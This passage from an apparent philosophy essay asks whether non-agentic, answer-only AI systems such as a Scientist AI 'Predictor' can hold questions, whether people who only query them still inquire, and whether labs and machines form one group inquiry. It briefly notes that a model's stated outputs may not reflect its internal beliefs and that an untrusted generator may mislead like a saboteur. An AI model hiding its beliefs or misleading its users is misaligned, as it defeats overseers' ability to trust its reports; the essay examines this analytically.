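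A question assigned by someone else can become a person's own, so a system that searches because someone queried it doesn't necessarily lack questions of its own. The disenchanted scientist got her question from somebody else. So did Masny's "apathetic detective", a mildly depressed policeman with thirty years' experience who has to find a bicycle thief. He doesn't care who the thief is, but he wants to do his job well, so he acquires the aim of finding the thief.

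The detective has more control over his means than the calculator does. If a witness proves unreliable, he finds another. He avoids plans that would get in the way of the investigation, and he returns to the case the next morning without anyone telling him to. Some AI systems fall between the two. A scaffold that always requests twenty explanations and averages the results carries out the user's intention as the calculator does. A system that chooses its own sources, abandons a line of reasoning that fails and keeps going until it can commit to an answer has much of what Daniel Friedman describes. The user's query then resembles an assignment more than the press of a key. The functional account gives no exact point at which one becomes the other.

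### Three ways of answering

Whether AI systems have beliefs is disputed, but much of the case for separating belief from inquiry requires only belief-like states, meaning internal states that carry information about whether something is true and that shape the system's answers. A system can have these states and return a probability without seeking anything. Yudkowsky's claim that good answers require optimization also requires only belief-like states. But Jane Friedman's claim that believing closes a question applies only to real beliefs. Daniel Friedman's account requires even more, since a question-directed intention is an intention to form a belief or some other settled attitude.

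These accounts have different implications depending on how the system reaches its answer. It might return an estimate in a single pass through a neural network, run a long computation directed at one query, or keep pursuing a question between queries.

| | Single pass | Long computation for one query | Pursuit between queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Jane Friedman** | The system has a credence and is at rest. | It is inquiring only if it aims to resolve the question, however much work it does. | If it has that aim, the question stays open for it even while it is idle. |
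| **Daniel Friedman** | There is no plan, so there is no question-directed intention. | It may have an intention if it controls the means and is trying to settle something. | Keeping the question and adjusting its plans are strong evidence of an intention. |
| **Yudkowsky** | The optimization took place earlier, when people built the system. | The system needs good strategies for thinking. | It also has reason to acquire information. |

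The case that a system can have beliefs without questions is strongest when it answers in a single pass. Bengio and colleagues compare this mode to the fast, intuitive thinking that psychologists call System 1. The system answers the biologist's query with a figure, without a search that could develop its own direction. They warn that these estimates can be incoherent and unreliable on unfamiliar questions, which is why the design includes the slower mode.

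The slower mode, which uses the Explainer, could involve a question-directed intention even if it reports only a probability. A figure of 70 percent does not settle which gene drives the disease, but it can completely answer the question of how probable it is, given the data, that gene A does. A system that kept trying new lines of reasoning until it could commit itself to this figure might well have an intention directed at the question about probability. Whether a system has such intentions therefore depends not only on whether it reports probabilities but also on who or what decides how the computation proceeds.

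Observers may find it hard to establish that a system has beliefs but no questions. Bengio and colleagues concede that inspecting the Explainer's statements only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is that a model's outputs need not reflect what it internally believes. The statements could look like the work of a fixed procedure even if some process in the network were choosing them for a purpose.

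The Predictor has no memory that would let it pursue a question between queries, but a scaffold could supply one. Suppose a program resubmits the biologist's query every night and emails her if the probability of gene A falls below 60 percent. The program keeps returning to her question, but it has no more intention than an alarm clock. Now suppose a more capable scaffold identifies that the estimate rests on one mouse study, searches for a second study, finds none and asks a laboratory to run one. It has kept the question, worked out what information it lacked and tried to get it, much as the detective does with his bicycle thief. Both programs could use exactly the same Predictor.

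## Is a person who only asks still inquiring?

When a scaffold finds gaps in the evidence and requests new studies, the biologist only has to type in her question and read the answer. It is unclear whether that counts as inquiring into the question.

### What asking is

Someone at a bus stop says, "What time does the bus come?" She doesn't know, she wants to know, and she expects the hearer to tell her. Habgood-Coote (2025), in *Asking a Question is a Proposal in Shared Inquiry*, calls the account that fits such cases the default view. On this view, a person who asks a question does three things:

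- She expresses an interrogative attitude toward it, such as curiosity.
- She aims to get an answer.
- She directs the hearer to provide one.

Other cases fit badly. A teacher who asks her class for the capital of Mali already knows it, so she is neither curious nor trying to find out. When a pupil gets it right, the teacher says "good!", whereas someone who had wanted to know would say "oh!" In an 1852 speech, Frederick Douglass asked what the Fourth of July is to the American slave, then answered the question himself. He wasn't directing his audience to reply. When David Hilbert put a list of unsolved problems to mathematicians in Paris in 1900, he hoped the whole field would work on them; he wasn't asking for information.

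On Habgood-Coote's alternative account, a speaker who asks a question proposes a plan in which she and the hearer share an intention to answer it. The plan may assign the answering to the hearer (as at the bus stop and in the classroom), to the speaker (as in Douglass's speech), or to both (as in Hilbert's). Its goal is common knowledge, meaning that each of them knows the answer, knows that the other knows it, and so on. A teacher can therefore have a reason to ask a question even when everyone in the room already knows the answer.

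The default view needs little adjustment if the hearer is a machine. The biologist can be curious and aim to get an answer whatever she is addressing. Only the third element fits awkwardly, because typing a query may be more like pressing a button than giving someone a direction.

Habgood-Coote's view is harder to apply to this case. A non-agentic system has no intentions to share with the person asking, and without memory it cannot keep the answer as common knowledge between them. Her query is then either a proposal that nobody can accept or a way to operate an instrument rather than an act of asking. The second description suits Scientist AI, whose Predictor doesn't accept questions.

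The biologist may still be inquiring. A father who reads a thermometer to find out whether his child has a fever is inquiring, though he has asked nobody anything and has no partner. On Habgood-Coote's account, a shared intention creates obligations for everyone who has it. A diner who says "Pass the salt!" has committed herself not to knock the salt out of the other person's hand, and perhaps to explain which grinder holds it. A colleague who took on the biologist's question would similarly owe her some help, such as pointing out that she had forgotten gene D, whereas the Predictor has no such obligation.

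People can also ask without wanting to know. Habgood-Coote describes two employees at a carpentry workshop, one of whom points to some planks and asks whether they are the right length. Neither is curious. They are doing their jobs, and could reasonably forget the answer once they had told their boss. On Daniel Friedman's account they may still be inquiring, since they intend to find out. But some people who ask don't intend even that. Falbo, in *Inquiry for the Mistaken and Confused*, points out that "How are you?" is usually just a greeting between strangers, whereas a therapist who says it to a patient wants to learn something. A technician who submits the biologist's queries from a printed list and never looks at the results is much like the strangers, asking without intending to find out.

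### Does wanting the answer require using the machine?

Suppose the biologist does want the answer. According to Jane Friedman, she is then subject to the Zetetic Instrumental Principle (ZIP), under which anyone who wants to figure out a question ought to take the necessary means to figuring it out. ZIP is the norm behind the Chrysler Building case, where inquiring into the number of windows conflicts with learning other things. A machine that gave the number in a second would remove most of that conflict.

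ZIP doesn't imply that people who have a reliable machine ought always to consult it, because a means is necessary only if the question can't be answered without it. If the biologist could identify the gene either by asking the system or by running an experiment, neither is necessary. She would violate ZIP only if she did nothing that could give her the answer.

Friedman chose the weak wording because her argument didn't need a stronger one. She leans toward a maximizing principle, that people ought to take the best means to their ends, but notes that this may demand too much and that perhaps good enough means should do. If the system is faster, cheaper and more accurate than anything else, the maximizing principle seems to favor asking it every time.

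The best way to inquire depends on the inquirer's goal. Friedman concentrates on urgent inquiries, such as whether the neighbors are home to lend a flashlight, where people usually want only a quick answer. A biologist may want to know how gene A causes the disease in enough detail to design a drug, and a probability alone, however accurate, is of little use for that. Someone doing a crossword could look up the solution in the back of the book, which is very reliable, but it isn't irrational for her not to look, because she wants to solve the puzzle herself.

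How best to inquire depends on the person as well as the question. Simpson (2022), in *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, argues that an inquirer's interests and temperament affect whether she does better, at a given moment, to gather outside evidence or to think. Even a maximizing version of ZIP therefore doesn't always require consulting the AI, but it makes consulting hard to avoid for anyone who wants only the answer, and soon.

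### May she go on after the answer?

A person who only asks may have to stop inquiring once the answer arrives, because Jane Friedman's norm forbids inquiring into a question while believing a complete answer to it. A related ignorance norm forbids inquiring into a question whose answer one already knows.

If the probability is 70 percent, the biologist may keep inquiring, since she has too little reason to believe that gene A is responsible. But suppose it is 99.5 percent and she comes to believe that gene A is responsible. If Friedman's norm is correct, she ought to stop inquiring into which gene it is, even though she has only read a number.

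Double-checking seems to show that the norm is too strict. Flamini (2024), in *On Interrogative Inquiries Without Suspended Judgement and Doxastic Neutrality*, reviews the main examples. In one, a surgeon checks again which kidney to remove. In another, from Elise Woodard, a student solves an algebra problem, gets x = 15, and puts 15 back into the equation to make sure. Both know the answer, and both seem to be doing what they should.

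Flamini doubts that these examples succeed. Seeking confirmation that something is true may not count as inquiring into whether it is true, and Falbo and Woodard both allow this possibility. The surgeon could tell her resident that she isn't trying to figure out which kidney to remove and just wants confirmation. Jared Millson argues that all confirmation-seeking is inquiry, because it sounds strange to say, "I'm not inquiring into whether it's the left kidney, but it's the left kidney, isn't it?" Flamini replies that this stops sounding strange once the speaker explains her purpose. He thinks attempts to disconfirm one's own belief make better counterexamples.

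The distinction could affect which experiments the biologist runs. If she only wants confirmation that gene A is responsible, she may repeat the mouse study and never consider gene D, whereas treating the question as open gives her a reason to look at the alternatives too.

Falbo proposes a more permissive norm, called Epistemic Improvement. Under this norm, a person may not inquire into a question if it would be rational for her to be sure that inquiring won't leave her better off with respect to it. She can become better off by learning the answer, but also by becoming more certain, understanding the matter more deeply, finding a mistake in her reasoning or giving up a false belief.

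This norm lets the biologist continue in several ways. She could read the mouse study, ask what the estimate would be without it, or run an experiment, and any of these might improve her position even if she already believes that gene A is responsible. Submitting the same query to the same system would help her much less. The data and the context would be the same, so the correct probability would be too, and she would learn little except how much the system's estimates vary. Epistemic Improvement sets a condition for inquiring but never obliges anyone to continue, so she can also accept the figure and stop.

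Falbo devised the norm with mistaken inquirers in mind. In one of her examples, Gertrude wonders why Bertrand Russell quit smoking. He never did, so her question has no true answer. Christopher Willard-Kyle's knowledge norm forbids inquiries like hers, because it permits people to inquire only into questions they know have a true answer. Falbo finds this too strict. In another example, a tourist named Jade asks a stranger where the local coffee shop is and learns that the town banned coffee years ago. Jade wrongly believed that the town had a coffee shop, but she wasn't necessarily wrong to ask, since asking was how she discovered her mistake.

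The biologist would be in a similar position if gene D caused the disease. But Jade discovers her mistake because the stranger rejects her question, while the Predictor takes the biologist's assumptions as given. To test her assumption, she has to submit it as a separate query: "Exactly one of genes A, B and C drives the disease." With the invented figures from the earlier example, the answer would be 80 percent, low enough to make her look further. In this case, the system can help her correct the question only if she thinks to doubt it.

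### What constant deferring costs

Paulson (2023), in *Epistemic Normativity & Epistemic Autonomy*, imagines an extreme case of people relying on a machine that is never wrong and that they no longer check. This "true belief machine" is modeled on Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives people pleasant experiences in a virtual world. In Paulson's version, a chip in a person's brain receives updates from a supercomputer and produces true beliefs. The person still moves around and looks normal. She has a better ratio of true to false beliefs than the most careful inquirer, but she no longer reflects, draws inferences or inquires.

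Paulson criticizes the theory that only true belief has epistemic value in its own right, and that inquiry is valuable only because it produces true beliefs. He finds it hard to accept the theory's implication that someone with the chip is just as well off epistemically as someone who reached the same beliefs by inquiring.

A defender of the theory might say that the person with the chip doesn't have beliefs, because having a belief partly means being disposed to draw inferences from it. Paulson replies that the defender must then explain, without appealing to accuracy, why beliefs are better than other states that are equally accurate. The defender might also say that the person has a worse life but is not worse off epistemically. Paulson answers that epistemology studies cognitive success in general, and that someone who doesn't use their faculties lacks part of that success.

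The argument rests on an intuition about two people with the same beliefs. A reader can share that intuition without concluding that people should give up many true beliefs to do their own inquiring. For example, a patient waiting for a cure would probably prefer that the biologist use the machine.

A person who asks also differs from a person with the chip because she decides what to ask and can think about the answer before she believes it. Paulson draws on Adam Carter's work to distinguish piecemeal from wholesale outsourcing. In Keith Lehrer's example, a man has a reliable thermometer implanted in his brain without his knowledge, and it gives him true beliefs about the temperature without his knowing where they come from. If he knew about the thermometer and its reliability, he could make sense of these beliefs, endorse their source and fit them in with the rest of what he thinks. A person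 with the chip could not do this, because the chip replaces the faculties needed to do it. An answer-only system resembles the thermometer the man knows about, provided that its users have good evidence of its reliability and keep thinking about its answers.

Even piecemeal deferring has drawbacks. In *Inquiring for yourself for others*, Winokur (2025) discusses the philosopher Jonathan Matheson's puzzle about why a novice should look into a subject herself when somebody else almost always knows more about it. Matheson concedes that expert testimony is usually the better route to knowledge, but he lists other benefits of examining the evidence directly. The novice may come to understand why something is true, which also equips her to deal with later objections, or she may come to understand a debate without settling it. She may also find an answer to a question she never asked, discover a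 new approach to some other problem, or become more humble.

An answer-only system could provide some of these benefits. The biologist can read the Explainer's statements, discover that the estimate depends on one mouse study, and ask what would follow if that study were wrong. Accidental discoveries are harder to replace. If she had dissected the mice herself, she might have noticed that their livers looked unusual. A system that answers only the query it receives is unlikely to mention the livers, even if they appear in the data.

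Some philosophers argue that inquiry aims at understanding rather than just true belief or knowledge. The 2025 chapter *Explanatory inquiry, achievement, and enhancement*, listed on PhilPeople, discusses a common argument for this view. On this argument, people can gain true beliefs and knowledge by offloading the work to others, but this does not satisfy the kind of curiosity that must be satisfied before an inquiry is properly closed. If so, the biologist could know from the system that gene A is responsible without having finished the inquiry.

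The most serious drawback of the division may be a loss of skill, because asking is itself a skill. Winokur's examples of general skills at inquiry include being able to ask, at the right time, whether there is evidence for a claim, how strong it is compared with the evidence against, whether to double-check, and whether to look for a new question instead. People who lack these skills are also easier to mislead. C. Thi Nguyen has observed that a feeling of clarity often leads people to stop inquiring, so a manipulator can exploit it by offering a bad theory that feels clear.

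Winokur argues that people can improve these skills by watching or joining someone slightly more skillful who is working on an unfamiliar problem. The problem should be hard enough to challenge that person but not so hard that she makes no progress. It also helps if she is trying to learn something. Woodard describes a woman named Eliza who double-checks her movie tickets only to calm an anxious friend. An observer has less to learn from someone who, like Eliza, isn't trying to find anything out, because she faces no real challenge.

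If a laboratory's senior members only submit queries, its junior members will see little of this kind of inquiry. They may still learn to ask well by asking often and seeing which questions prove useful. Winokur argues philosophically and does not measure how people's skills change. But the division relies on people who ask well, and it could remove one of the ways they learn to do so.

### People already defer to experts

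One reply is that none of this is new, since people already take the word of doctors and plumbers and still think for themselves. Paulson agrees that deferring to medical experts about medicine is not a lapse of autonomy. For Matheson, intellectual autonomy includes good judgment about when to rely on your own thinking and when to rely on other people's. In an article from the John Templeton Foundation, he compares it to "being a good executive manager of your inquiry." Someone with a leaky faucet may learn a lot by trying to fix it, but if it keeps leaking, she should perhaps call a plumber.

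The reply shows that asking for an answer can be a good way to inquire, but it gives less support to asking one system about everything. A patient who defers to her doctor about her kidneys still makes up her own mind about her job and her politics. With a system that answers questions in every field, she could defer on these too, one sensible decision at a time, until she had outsourced nearly all of her inquiry.

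She would also have fewer opinions to compare. Neil Levy, whom Winokur discusses, recommends that novices do "shallow research", looking through the available expert testimony without analyzing the raw evidence. This lets a person defer while still exercising some judgment. If the experts all got their opinions from the same system, their agreement would give her much weaker evidence that they were right.

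Deferring to an AI is least like deferring to an expert when the person asking is herself an expert. A patient who defers to a doctor relies on researchers who have examined the evidence and criticized one another's work. The biologist is one of those researchers. If she and her colleagues defer to the machine, there may be nobody who has examined the evidence. Matheson's puzzle is about novices, who could rarely have done better than the experts. It gives researchers no general reason to stop examining the evidence, though they would have a reason to stop on many particular questions if the machine were reliably better than they are.

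### How much of the question she keeps

On the main accounts of inquiry, the biologist can still be an inquirer if all she does is ask. She can wonder which gene is responsible, intend to settle the question and act on that intention, even if only by typing. That is enough for Jane Friedman, Daniel Friedman and Guilielmo. None of their accounts requires her to find the answer herself, so someone can be an inquirer and still have very little control over her inquiry.

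For a person who only asks, wanting the answer is the part of holding a question that is easiest to keep. She can stay curious until the AI answers. But she can also ask without wanting the answer, as the carpenters show.

The choice of question is also still hers if she decided what to ask, even if she left out gene D by mistake. If she copied the query from somebody else's list, asking it does not make the choice hers.

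Directing the search requires more than asking. A biologist who submits one query and accepts the figure has directed her inquiry only briefly. Another who tests her own assumption, doubts the mouse study, and turns down a suggested experiment in favor of a different one is directing the search, even if every probability she uses comes from the system.

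## Can people and a machine carry out one inquiry together?

The biologist works with a chemist who purifies proteins, a technician who breeds the mice and a statistician who analyzes the results. None of them does the whole inquiry, and most research works this way. So perhaps it doesn't matter that an answer-only system has no questions, or that the biologist finds few of the answers herself. The biologist and the system might together make up one inquirer. Whether they can depends on what makes the work of several participants a single inquiry.

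### What makes an inquiry a group's

*Group Inquiry* starts from an account of what one person does on purpose. A woman is intentionally painting a fence if she is painting it, she intends to paint it, and she is painting it because she intends to. Habgood-Coote carries this pattern over to groups. A group G is inquiring into a question Q if and only if:

1. Some members of G are inquiring into Q or into subquestions of Q.
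2. G intends to inquire into Q by following some strategy.
3. The active members are doing their parts because of G's intention.

Suppose a team of detectives is investigating a murder. One looks into who had a motive and another examines the forensic evidence. They are inquiring together into who committed the murder because both are working from the team's plan. Two amateurs who looked into the same murder without knowing of each other would not be inquiring as a group.

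On this account, a group's intention is whatever does for the group what an intention does for a person. It comes out of the group's deliberation, inclines the group to take the steps its goal requires, and rules out conflicting plans. When two friends talk something over, each of them does all of this. In a large project, one team may choose the goal, another check the plan against what the group believes, and others work out the details, so nobody needs to have the whole intention in mind.

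Habgood-Coote requires so little of individual members because he thinks the leading theories of group action fail for large projects with a chain of command. Philosophers developed those theories from cases like two people going for a walk or painting a house together.

- John Searle and Michael Bratman require the active members to intend that the group do the thing in question. But a worker in a pin factory may care only about her wages, and a spy from a rival workshop may want the factory to fail.
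- Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller require each participant to believe that the others will do their parts. But many of the people who enriched uranium for the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, did not know what they were making, let alone who else was helping.
- Margaret Gilbert requires the members to commit themselves jointly to the activity. Habgood-Coote thinks this suits groups in which everyone agrees on a plan, but not groups in which a few leaders decide and the rest carry out pieces of it.

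An answer-only system has no intentions and makes no commitments, so most of these theories exclude it. Habgood-Coote's account seems more likely to include it.

### Indifferent workers and saboteurs

Habgood-Coote tests his account on participants who don't share the group's aim. A worker in a car factory does what her manager tells her and doesn't care whether any cars get made. Similarly, a volunteer sorts galaxies because she likes free computer games. A saboteur does a factory worker's normal duties while intending that the factory make no cars, and another volunteer mislabels galaxies on purpose to hinder the astronomers.

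Habgood-Coote leaves open whether these people are taking part in the group's action, which depends on how we read "because" in the third condition. On a loose reading, the group's intention only has to be among the causes of what they do. The factory worker then takes part, since she follows her manager's orders and they express the group's plan. So does the volunteer, since the game exists only because astronomers wanted their galaxies sorted. Even the saboteur takes part, since the group's plan is one cause of her behavior, along with her own plan. On a strict reading, the intention has to explain what they do in the special way that intentions explain intentional actions, not merely cause it. Indifferent and hostile people may then fall outside the group, and he says they would be "more like tools for the collective action."

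The loose reading seems to admit the Predictor, but if a causal link were enough for membership, the centrifuge would be a member too. The laboratory's plan to find the gene explains why someone submitted the query, and so why the system returned 70 percent, but it also explains why the centrifuge spun. Habgood-Coote's conditions avoid this result only because they apply to members, so we must already know who the members are to use them. The first condition is also harder to meet than the third. A Predictor that answers in a single pass has a belief-like state but isn't trying to settle anything, so it isn't inquiring even into a subquestion.

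On the strict reading, the factory worker has a better claim than the machine. She understands an order as an order and could refuse it. If a part doesn't fit, she tries another way of attaching it. She works to keep her job, and this leads her to adopt the group's plan as a guide to what she does. The Predictor has no reasons of its own to do so.

The laboratory's intention explains why the machine answered, but not which answer it gave. This doesn't distinguish the machine from a member, because the same is true of any honest observer. An astronomer's intention explains why she looked at a galaxy, but the shape she reports should depend on the galaxy. Unlike the machine, she asks for a better image if the first one is blurred.

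A Predictor with no aims can't sabotage the group's inquiry or work toward the group's aims. On the strict reading, the system is therefore more clearly a tool the closer LawZero's designers come to building it without aims. The untrusted generator that suggests hypotheses is more like the volunteer who mislabels galaxies, because its suggestions may be misleading.

A group can still use a tool for part of what intending involves. An answer-only system can check whether a plan fits what the group believes, since the laboratory can ask it how likely the plan is to succeed. Habgood-Coote allows different teams to do different parts of intending, and his account does not rule out one of those teams using a machine.

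Someone could insist on the loose reading and accept that it counts some odd cases as group inquiry. Habgood-Coote points out that if we are permissive enough about both intention and explanation, prediction markets, scientific disciplines and democratic societies may all be carrying out group inquiries, although their participants pursue many different aims. A biologist and her machine could then be carrying one out too, but we would learn little about who holds the question by calling them a group.

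For most laboratories, whether the machine counts as an inquirer doesn't affect whether the people are inquiring. The account requires only *some* members to be working on the question, so a laboratory that uses the machine as an instrument can meet all three conditions without counting it. The people and the machine carry out one inquiry in the same sense that astronomers and a telescope do.

Whether the machine is only a tool matters when the people stop working on the question. Suppose a director picks a topic and turns to other things, a technician pastes in queries without reading the results, and a scaffold does the rest. The institute may still intend to find the answer. But if the machine is only a tool, no member is inquiring into any part of the question, so the first condition fails and the institute is no longer inquiring, even if it keeps receiving answers.

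### Joining by commitment

Habgood-Coote's account does not explain what makes someone a member of a group. In *A Conservative Approach to Group Inquiry*, Smith (2023) defends one of the older theories, Gilbert's, as already explaining this. On Gilbert's view, people become a "plural subject" when each openly expresses readiness to do something with the others, and they all know this.

The chain of command is supposed to be the problem for this view. Smith answers with Gilbert's distinction between two kinds of joint commitment. In a basic joint commitment, everyone commits directly to a particular thing, such as taking a walk. In a non-basic one, the members have jointly authorized a person or body to make further commitments for them. Laboratory employees may give this authorization just by signing a contract and continuing to show up for work. The directors can then commit the whole laboratory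 to a question that its technicians have never considered.

In Smith's example, four lead researchers notice an unexpected phenomenon, decide that the laboratory should explain it, and tell the staff. The laboratory then has the question, even if some of the staff think that earlier results already explain the phenomenon and others just do whatever paperwork reaches their desks. They have to treat the question as open only when they act as members of the laboratory. The inquiry ends when the laboratory lets some explanation stand as its answer. The directors may choose the answer, the members may vote on it, or they may leave it to whoever writes the paper. Members can still doubt the answer in private.

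Smith extends the account to a physics paper with 5,154 authors. The leaders of existing teams could have agreed to collaborate and then instructed their staff, though the authors almost certainly never met to agree on a question. He treats the Manhattan Project the same way. Each worker commits to following a supervisor, the supervisor commits to passing results upward, and whoever is at the top intends to enrich uranium.

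This works well for people with contracts and supervisors. It is less convincing for the volunteer with the galaxy game, who has shown that she is ready to play but has not obviously authorized anyone to commit her to a question in astronomy. Smith could reply that she isn't a member of the group, and that anyone who disagrees must explain what a group is. That is a fair demand, because without such an explanation it is hard to say why the centrifuge shouldn't count as a member too.

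A participant with no intentions has a weak claim to membership on Smith's view. He counts a worker who cares only about her paycheck as a member because she continues to function as one, which he takes as a sign that she still is one. An answer-only system also functions reliably. But the worker's conduct is a sign of a commitment she made when she took the job, and the system never made one. It can't express readiness to join, and nobody could reasonably reproach it for going back on its word.

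The AI system's answers can still belong to the laboratory's inquiry. Smith imagines a researcher who breaks into the laboratory to run an experiment she means to publish on her own. She may have the same question as her colleagues, but her experiment is not part of their inquiry because she isn't doing it for the group. Similarly, if the biologist and a rival submitted identical queries, each query would belong to the inquiry it was submitted for, even though the system did the same thing both times.

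The laboratory might also want the system to settle questions for it. Gilbert gives a "person or body of persons" the authority to make further commitments, which leaves out a machine. But the directors could commit the laboratory to accepting any answer that the system rates above 99 percent. The commitment would be theirs, and the scaffold would only apply it. Gilbert allows a group to believe something that none of its members believes, so on Smith's account the laboratory could then believe that gene A is responsible even if no member does. Critics of Gilbert object that people can't choose their beliefs, so a group that merely adopts a position may not believe it. The objection seems particularly strong when the group adopts the position through a threshold in a program.

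### What members owe one another

*Zetetic rights and wrong(ing)s* (2025) argues that members of a shared inquiry also have rights, including a right to aid, a right against interference and a right to influence the course of the inquiry. If the laboratory dismisses a junior researcher's idea about gene D without hearing her out, it may wrong her. If the biologist closes the program before reading its answer, she has wasted some computing time, but it's hard to see whom she has wronged. The right to influence the inquiry is especially relevant because supporters of the division want a machine that contributes a great deal to an inquiry but has no say in where it goes. If members have a right to that say, the proposal already treats the machine as less than a member.

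Members also answer for their work. Scientists routinely depend on colleagues' results that they can't check themselves. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen 2023) says philosophers largely accept that this takes trust and not just reliance, and that trust is possible only between agents who can be held accountable. Opaque AI systems create a problem for this view, because no accountable person understands everything that affects the systems' output. *Of opaque oracles* replies that depending on AI in science raises no new problem for social epistemology, and offers AlphaFold2, a system that predicts protein structures, as a counterexample.

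The reply is plausible for results that people can test independently. A laboratory can determine a protein's structure by experiment, compare it with the prediction, and learn how far to rely on the system without trusting it as a colleague. The biologist can do something similar for gene A. But she has less evidence for judging how far to rely on the system if a claim would take ten years to test, or if she could test it only with the same system's help.

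### Knowing what no member knows

If the machine isn't a member of the group, it is unclear who knows a result that only the machine can put together. Groups do seem to know things that none of their members know. In *Group Knowledge, Questions, and the Division of Epistemic Labour*, Habgood-Coote adapts an example from the philosopher Alexander Bird in which NASA builds a space shuttle. A programmer writes the software, a chemist makes the fuel and an engineer builds the fuselage. None of them knows how to do the others' jobs, so NASA knows how to build a shuttle even though nobody who works there does. Most people seem to agree. In a survey of 116 people about a very similar case, average agreement on a scale from 1 to 7 was 6.48 that the group knew how, 3.10 that any member knew how, and 1.68 that each member did.

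*Comparing Knowledge* (2025) contains a small formal model of such a group. A box holds two coins, each showing heads or tails, so there are four possibilities. Three people each have one piece of information:

- The first knows which side the first coin shows.
- The second knows which side the second coin shows.
- The third knows only whether the two coins match.

Each piece of information rules out two of the four possibilities, so nobody knows what is in the box. But any two of the three could work it out together. For example, if the first coin shows heads and the coins match, both show heads. Logicians call this distributed knowledge.

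Habgood-Coote requires more than distributed knowledge, for two reasons. If a NASA employee called Allie knows that her keys are in the fridge, it doesn't follow that NASA knows. And knowledge can be in the wrong place. In a string quartet preparing to play from memory, the first violinist has learned both violin parts, but the second violinist hasn't learned hers. The quartet has all the knowledge that the piece requires and still doesn't know how to play it at the concert. He therefore proposes that a group knows an answer p to a question when four conditions hold:

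1. Some of its members know partial answers, or answers to subquestions.
2. Those answers combine to give p.
3. The group can act on p when it is working normally.
4. It can do so because of what its members know.

He offers this as one way for a group to know something, not necessarily the only way.

Suppose forty laboratories have each measured one step in a disease, and only the AI system can fit their results together. It works out how gene A causes the disease, and a scaffold uses the result to order the next round of supplies before anyone has read it. If the laboratories are organized to act as one group, the group may already know the answer, though no person does. Its members know the parts of the answer, those parts together make up the full answer, and the group is acting on it because of what its members know. *Group Inquiry* includes a similar case, in which members of a United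 Nations commission each study part of how the world's population is changing and an automated process combines their findings. A tool can combine answers because doing so does not require being a member of the group.

Once the biologist reads the result, she may know it too, as a parent knows a child's temperature from a reliable thermometer. She may still not know why the result is reliable. Habgood-Coote suggests that a group can also know why when different specialists each know part of the reason.

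On this account, however, the group doesn't know the answer if some of its parts are in the machine alone. Suppose the system's answer depends on millions of instrument readings that no person has looked at, and the answer goes straight to an automated laboratory. The group can act on the answer, but not because of anything its members know. Habgood-Coote lists this as one of four ways a group can be ignorant, and it would apply here even if the answer were correct and the experiments succeeded. The other three are that the members don't know the parts, that the parts don't add up to the answer, and that the group can't act on it.

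Bird would probably disagree. In his view, a group knows something if a social process produced it, the process filters out falsehoods, and the result is available for the group to use. No individual has to know it, so the automated laboratory's results might qualify. One reason to prefer Habgood-Coote's view is that it explains how groups lose knowledge. In *Collective practical knowledge is a fragmented interrogative capacity* (2022), Habgood-Coote draws on the historian Marie Hicks's account of how Britain replaced a largely female computing workforce with male managers in the 1960s and lost what those women had learned. On Habgood-Coote's view, a laboratory that dismissed its chemists because a system could answer their questions would lose knowledge in the same way, even if the answers stayed just as good. On Bird's view, it might lose nothing until the answers got worse. Both views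 are defensible, but only Habgood-Coote's would let the laboratory recognize a loss before something went wrong.

The third condition also limits what an answer-only system can add. The system may be able to work out many things that nobody has asked about, but the laboratory can't act on them, and so doesn't know them, until someone submits the query. Members can also keep the group from knowing something by refusing to believe it. If the biologist's colleagues all think the system is wrong about gene A and block any use of the result, the group can't act on it, even though its members have every part of the answer between them.

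### Five ways to divide the labor

Habgood-Coote models the organization of a group inquiry on conversation, following Robert Stalnaker and Craige Roberts. The people in a conversation keep a kind of scoreboard that records what they are taking for granted, which questions they have committed themselves to answering, and what each of them is going to do. To assert something is to propose adding it to what everyone takes for granted.

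Large inquiries need a plan as well. Habgood-Coote distinguishes the object question, which a group wants to resolve, from the methodological question of how to resolve it. For the biologist, these are "Which gene drives the disease?" and "How shall we find out?" Neither is part of the other, since learning that a mouse experiment is the best method rules out none of the genes. Some object questions are too laborious for one person, and others need several kinds of expertise. The group then has to decide how to split the question, who will take each part, in what order to work and how to combine the results.

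He distinguishes five things that a group can divide among its members. A laboratory could share some of them with an answer-only system more easily than others.

| What the group divides | Example | Can people share it with an answer-only system? |
|---|---|---|
| Object question | Each gene gets its own query. | Yes, once someone has split the question. |
| Methodological question | Should the laboratory test mice or cells first? | Partly. The system can estimate how well each method would work, but people have to adopt one. |
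| Scoreboard | What does the laboratory accept, and what is still open? | Not with the Predictor, which has no memory. A scaffold can keep the record. |
| Evidence | Several results favor gene A, but none settles the matter. | Yes. Weighing evidence is the Predictor's main job. |
| Option question | Which causes are possible at all? | Only to a limited extent. The system can assess a list that someone gives it. |

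Evidence is the easiest to share. Suppose that gene A starts with a probability of one in three, and that three laboratories each have a result that is three times as likely if gene A is responsible as if it isn't. One such result raises the odds from 1:2 to 3:2, or 60 percent. All three together raise them to 27:2, or about 93 percent. No laboratory could be that confident from its own result alone, but a system that has all three can combine them at once. This calculation assumes that the results are independent. If all three laboratories bought their mice from the same contaminated colony, 93 percent is much too high. A technician who knows about the colony could correct the figure, but only if somebody puts what she knows into the data or the query.

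The methodological question is harder to divide. One way is for different teams to use different methods and see whether their answers agree. One team could ask the system and another could run a new experiment, though agreement would mean less if the system had learned from an earlier run of the same experiment. Somebody also has to choose the methods. Habgood-Coote mentions several theories of what it is to answer a practical question like "How shall we find out?" On one of them, answering it means forming a belief about what one ought to do, and the system could help by giving the probability that testing mice first is best. On the others, it means making a decision or forming an intention, which a non-agentic system cannot do.

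Keeping the scoreboard is partly clerical work. In Polymath projects, where mathematicians work on a problem together online, a moderator writes progress reports and a wiki records where things stand. A scaffold could do much of this. But adding a claim to the scoreboard means starting to take it for granted, and a probability of 93 percent isn't enough to settle whether the laboratory should do that. If the directors have the scaffold add every claim above a set probability, the researchers may build on claims that none of them has agreed to accept.

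Option questions are about what the possible answers to another question are. A group can divide this work by having different members try different sets of answers. The Predictor can estimate the probability that a set is complete, but someone else has to propose the set.

Sharing the object question also depends on someone else. The system can estimate how likely it is that mice without gene A stay healthy, and it can do the same for a thousand other statements overnight. The estimate can help the biologist only after someone or something recognizes that the health of those mice bears on her question.

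## Who breaks a question into smaller ones?

The health of some mice is relevant to the biologist's question only because of background facts about what the gene does in mice and in people. Other small questions are relevant to a larger one by logic alone, and a machine can find those without any biological facts.

### The subquestion relation

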